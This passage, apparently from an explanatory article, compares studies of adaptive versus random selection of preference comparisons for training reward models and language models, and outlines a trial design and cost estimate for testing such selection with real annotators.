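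Oh and colleagues suggest that adaptive selection may protect fragile models from such failures, but the evidence is weak. Average losses of more than nine points occurred in six of the 27 settings with random selection and in three with adaptive selection. On UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets, these losses were equally common under both methods. A Llama model on that dataset collapsed only under random selection with one judge and only under adaptive selection with another.

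The adaptive rule was also slow. One cycle took 181 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 9 seconds for random selection, because the rule has to generate and score many responses that it never uses.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reached a much more favorable conclusion with a different set of candidates. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote one response apiece, which gave 435 possible pairs. A selection rule chose one pair, and a large language model labeled it. The researchers used the finished datasets to train a reward model and a language model with 8 billion parameters.

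The two new rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, are designed to find pairs of responses with large differences in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which it calculates by adding a margin of error to one response's score and subtracting one from the other's. Suppose response A has an estimated score of 2 ± 0.5, B has 0.5 ± 0.2 and C has 0.8 ± 1.5. The largest plausible gap is 2.2 between A and B and 3.2 between A and C, so the rule picks A and C, even though B has the lowest estimate. DRTS randomly draws two sets of plausible scores and pairs the best response in one set with the worst in the other.

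The table shows the gains over the untrained model in percentage points, for about 60,000 comparisons. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as noise.

| Selection rule | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that may be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
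| Large gap, DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large gap, DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, with no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The large-gap rules clearly beat random selection on both measures. For the language model, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The advantage was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 of these comparisons to match the results of the other methods' full datasets. Choosing the most uncertain preferences was worse than random selection for the language model, and its small advantage for the reward model was within the noise.

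More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The lead also depended on the training method. Random selection did much better when either of two alternatives replaced direct preference optimization, although it still needed large datasets to do so.

### Why an easy comparison can be a good training example

The dataset in the last row of the table pairs responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Nobody labels the pairs, so the data can't contain any new information about preferences. Yet it produced the best language model and by far the worst reward model.

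A test item and a training example have different purposes. An examiner learns nothing from a test item if they already know how the person will answer, but a student can learn a lot from a worked example even if the teacher already knows the solution. Similarly, a comparison with an obvious winner reveals almost nothing about annotators, but the language model still learns from it which kind of response to produce.

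The mathematics of direct preference optimization supports this. Each label makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, and the strength of this adjustment depends on what the language model has already learned, not on the difference in quality. At the start of training, the language model is identical to the reference model it is measured against, so it implicitly rates every comparison at 50-50 and all labels have the same strength. Some labels will favor the worse response, though, and these cancel out part of the others. If annotators prefer the better response with probability p, the net adjustment is proportional to

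p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Here are the three accuracy gaps from the earlier example again:

| Gap | Chance that annotators prefer the better response | Net adjustment toward the better response | Information about the accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.089 |

The medium gap is best for estimating the weight, and the large gap is best for training the language model. The small gap is worst for both because nearly half of its labels are wrong. Two rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* were good at finding two strong responses, but the gap in quality was too small for the language model to learn much from the pairs.

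The calculation applies only to the start of training and assumes that the two responses differ in a way that matters. If the worse response is gibberish, the language model learns only to avoid gibberish, which it probably wouldn't have written anyway.

It also doesn't explain why the large-gap rules helped the reward model. One likely reason is that DeltaUCB and DRTS account for uncertainty, so they often pick responses for which the current model's estimates are uncertain. Another is that responses from 30 different models vary in many ways, so pairs with a large gap in quality also tend to have large feature differences. The Qwen dataset has large gaps too, but its pairs always come from the same two models, so a reward model can do well by learning to recognize the larger model's writing.

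### Why the results differ

The main experiments compare as follows:

| Study | What it trained | Candidates | Source of labels | Result of adaptive selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model | Ten responses per prompt | Reward model | D-optimal selection best of eight methods |
| Zhao and Jun | Final layer of a reward model | Recorded pairs | People | Greedy rule better than random |
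| Zhou and Biyik | Small reward model for control tasks | Pairs of movements | Formula with errors | Better than random for three of five methods |
| Zhou and Biyik | The same | Pairs of movements | Crowd of people | No better than random |
| Oh and colleagues | Language model | Responses from the model in training | Reward models and GPT-5 | Lower average than random in 17 of 27 settings |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Both | Responses from 30 models | Language model | Large-gap rules much better than random |

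The goal explains only some of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues also trained a language model and looked for large gaps, so their rule should have benefited from the same effect. A major difference is how the two studies predicted the gaps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a separate reward model, which it retrained on all the labels collected so far. Oh and colleagues inferred the rewards from how far the language model had moved from its starting point. At the beginning the model hadn't moved at all, so every predicted gap was zero and the rule had no basis for choosing between pairs. Later, the predicted gaps reflected only what the language model had already learned.

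The candidates also differed. With 30 models of very different sizes, a good rule can find responses much better than anything the model in training would write. When that model writes all the candidates, even a perfect rule can't select anything better than the model can write. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own responses are already so relevant to training that random pairs work well. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that a developer should consider improving the candidates before improving the selection rule. Doing so takes a lot of computing, since 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts add up to 1.8 million.

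Oh and colleagues also argue that modern language models already contain most of the knowledge they need, so careful selection adds little. This is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate this effect, because the models they compared differ in more than strength. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found large gains with a model slightly bigger than any of theirs, so a capable starting model doesn't rule out a benefit. Neither study tested models close in size to the leading ones.

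The source of the labels may matter most for the invented project, but the evidence about it is the weakest. Four of the five studies in the table used only models or formulas as annotators in their main comparisons. Simulated annotators don't get tired, and most apply one standard throughout. Results with recorded human labels are mixed. Zhao and Jun found a benefit, and BAL-PM needed a third fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries, but Zhou and Biyik found no benefit. In the PRISM experiment by Liu, Shi and Sun, adaptively choosing only the comparisons was slightly worse than choosing at random.

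Even recorded labels can't show how people react to adaptive selection, because the annotators who provided them saw an ordinary mix of comparisons. If an adaptive method gave annotators one long, unusual or closely matched pair after another, they might work more slowly or make more errors. Researchers can measure this only by running an experiment that selects comparisons while people are answering.

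### A trial with live answers

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, ran such an experiment, though not with a reward model. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, how hospitals should allocate scarce intensive care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers had used British hospital data to simulate 25 possible policies, which differed in outcomes such as the number of life-years saved and the chance of survival in each age group.

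Every participant answered ten adaptive and ten random questions, each asking which of two policies they preferred. Half started with the adaptive questions and half with the random ones, with three short puzzles in between to reduce the influence of the first set on the second. The researchers calculated one recommended policy from each set of answers and asked the participant to choose between the two, without revealing which was which. Because each person tried both methods, differences between people could not favor either one.

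The adaptive method tracks all the preferences compatible with a person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency. It then asks the question that would allow the best recommendation if the person gave the least helpful answer. The researchers calculated the next question in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine answers, to avoid delays that could reveal the method.

After exclusions for inattention and similar problems, 193 participants remained. Of the 155 who preferred one recommendation, 94 chose the one based on adaptive questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The adaptive method's share was 61%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The researchers report the difference of 33 people as a 21% advantage, but this doesn't mean that the method needs 21% fewer questions. They found no sign that the order of the two sets affected the result.

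This is good evidence that adaptive questions can help with real people, but the setting favored them. The method had to learn 16 weights for one person and choose among 25 known policies, whereas the invented project has to learn thousands of weights from 40 people and score responses that don't exist yet. The experiment's design is easier to transfer to the project than its result. Johnston and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 2,255 wine consumers each answered questions from two competing methods, so this design works on a larger scale too.

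### A fair trial for the invented project

The developer can't afford to buy 2,000 labels for each of several methods and repeat the project with 20 seeds. A trial therefore needs both a simulation with recorded labels, which can be repeated without buying new ones, and a smaller comparison with the project's own annotators.

For the simulation, the developer takes a public dataset of human comparisons, draws 20,000 candidates and hides their labels. Each method then chooses 2,000 candidates, in ten batches of 200, and the developer reveals their labels. The reward models trained on these labels are tested on several thousand other comparisons drawn at random. Random selection should follow the same subject targets and the same caps on prompts as the adaptive methods. Otherwise, an adaptive method might do better only because its batches were more varied.

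Running more seeds allows the simulation to detect smaller differences between methods. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.2 points with three seeds and 0.5 points with 20. For each seed, all methods should start from the same random first batch, which removes some of the variation. The developer should also tune each method's settings with equal effort.

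The most useful result is the number of labels saved. If adaptive selection needs 1,200 labels to reach the accuracy that random selection reaches with 2,000, it saves 40% of the labels, and the developer can calculate how much money that saves. A difference in accuracy after the last batch is harder to interpret, because accuracy may have nearly levelled off under both methods by then.

The comparison with live annotators could divide the project's 2,000 labels like this:

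| Purpose | Labels |
|---|---|
| Random first batch, used by both methods | 200 |
| Adaptive selection, five rounds of 100 | 500 |
| Random selection, five rounds of 100 | 500 |
| Random test set | 500 |
| Clear comparisons and repeats | 300 |

In each of the five rounds, every annotator gets comparisons from both methods in a mixed order, without knowing which is which. The adaptive method may learn only from the first batch and its own labels. If it also used the labels from the random half, the developer would be testing a combination of the two methods. For each method, the developer then trains a reward model on the 700 labels available to it, repeats the training with several seeds, and compares the two methods' average results on the test set. After the trial, the final reward model can use all the labels.

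This part of the trial can detect only large differences in accuracy. Suppose the best possible accuracy is 80%, random selection reaches 72% with 700 labels, and the remaining gap is inversely proportional to the number of labels. If each adaptive label is worth two random ones, the adaptive method has the equivalent of 1,200 random labels and reaches about 75.3%. If the two reward models make different predictions for 15% of the test comparisons, the trial has only about a 50% chance of detecting this difference. A statistically insignificant result therefore wouldn't show that adaptive selection is useless.

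The live comparison is better suited to measuring the annotators' work. The developer can compare the time per label and, if the repeats are split evenly between the two methods, check for large differences in consistency. If adaptive comparisons take 72 seconds on average and random ones take 60, then 500 adaptive labels take as long as 600 random ones. The developer should compare the methods at equal annotation time and reduce the estimated saving to account for the slower labels. In the simulation, 1,200 adaptive labels would take as long as 1,440 random ones, and the saving would fall from 40% to 28%.

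If the reward model will be used to train a language model, the developer should test that step too, since better predictions don't always lead to better policies. The developer can approximate this test without full training by having each reward model choose the best of eight responses to new prompts, then asking people to judge only the prompts where the choices differ. Detecting a win rate of 55% still takes about 785 judgments, so this test would need a separate budget. After full training, the developer should also run standard benchmarks and read some of the responses, because a high win rate can hide a collapse like Gemma-2B's.

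The comparison should include computing costs, but they matter less when people supply the labels. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, adaptive selection added 172 seconds per cycle. If a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, that time costs 19 cents, about what an annotator paid $14 an hour earns in 50 seconds. Building and checking the selection system is likely to cost more. Suppose the setup costs $10,000 including computing, each label costs $5, and adaptive selection saves 28% of the labels. A project that would need 2,000 labels with random selection would save $2,800 on labels. The savings would cover the setup cost only if the project would need about 7,100 labels with random selection.
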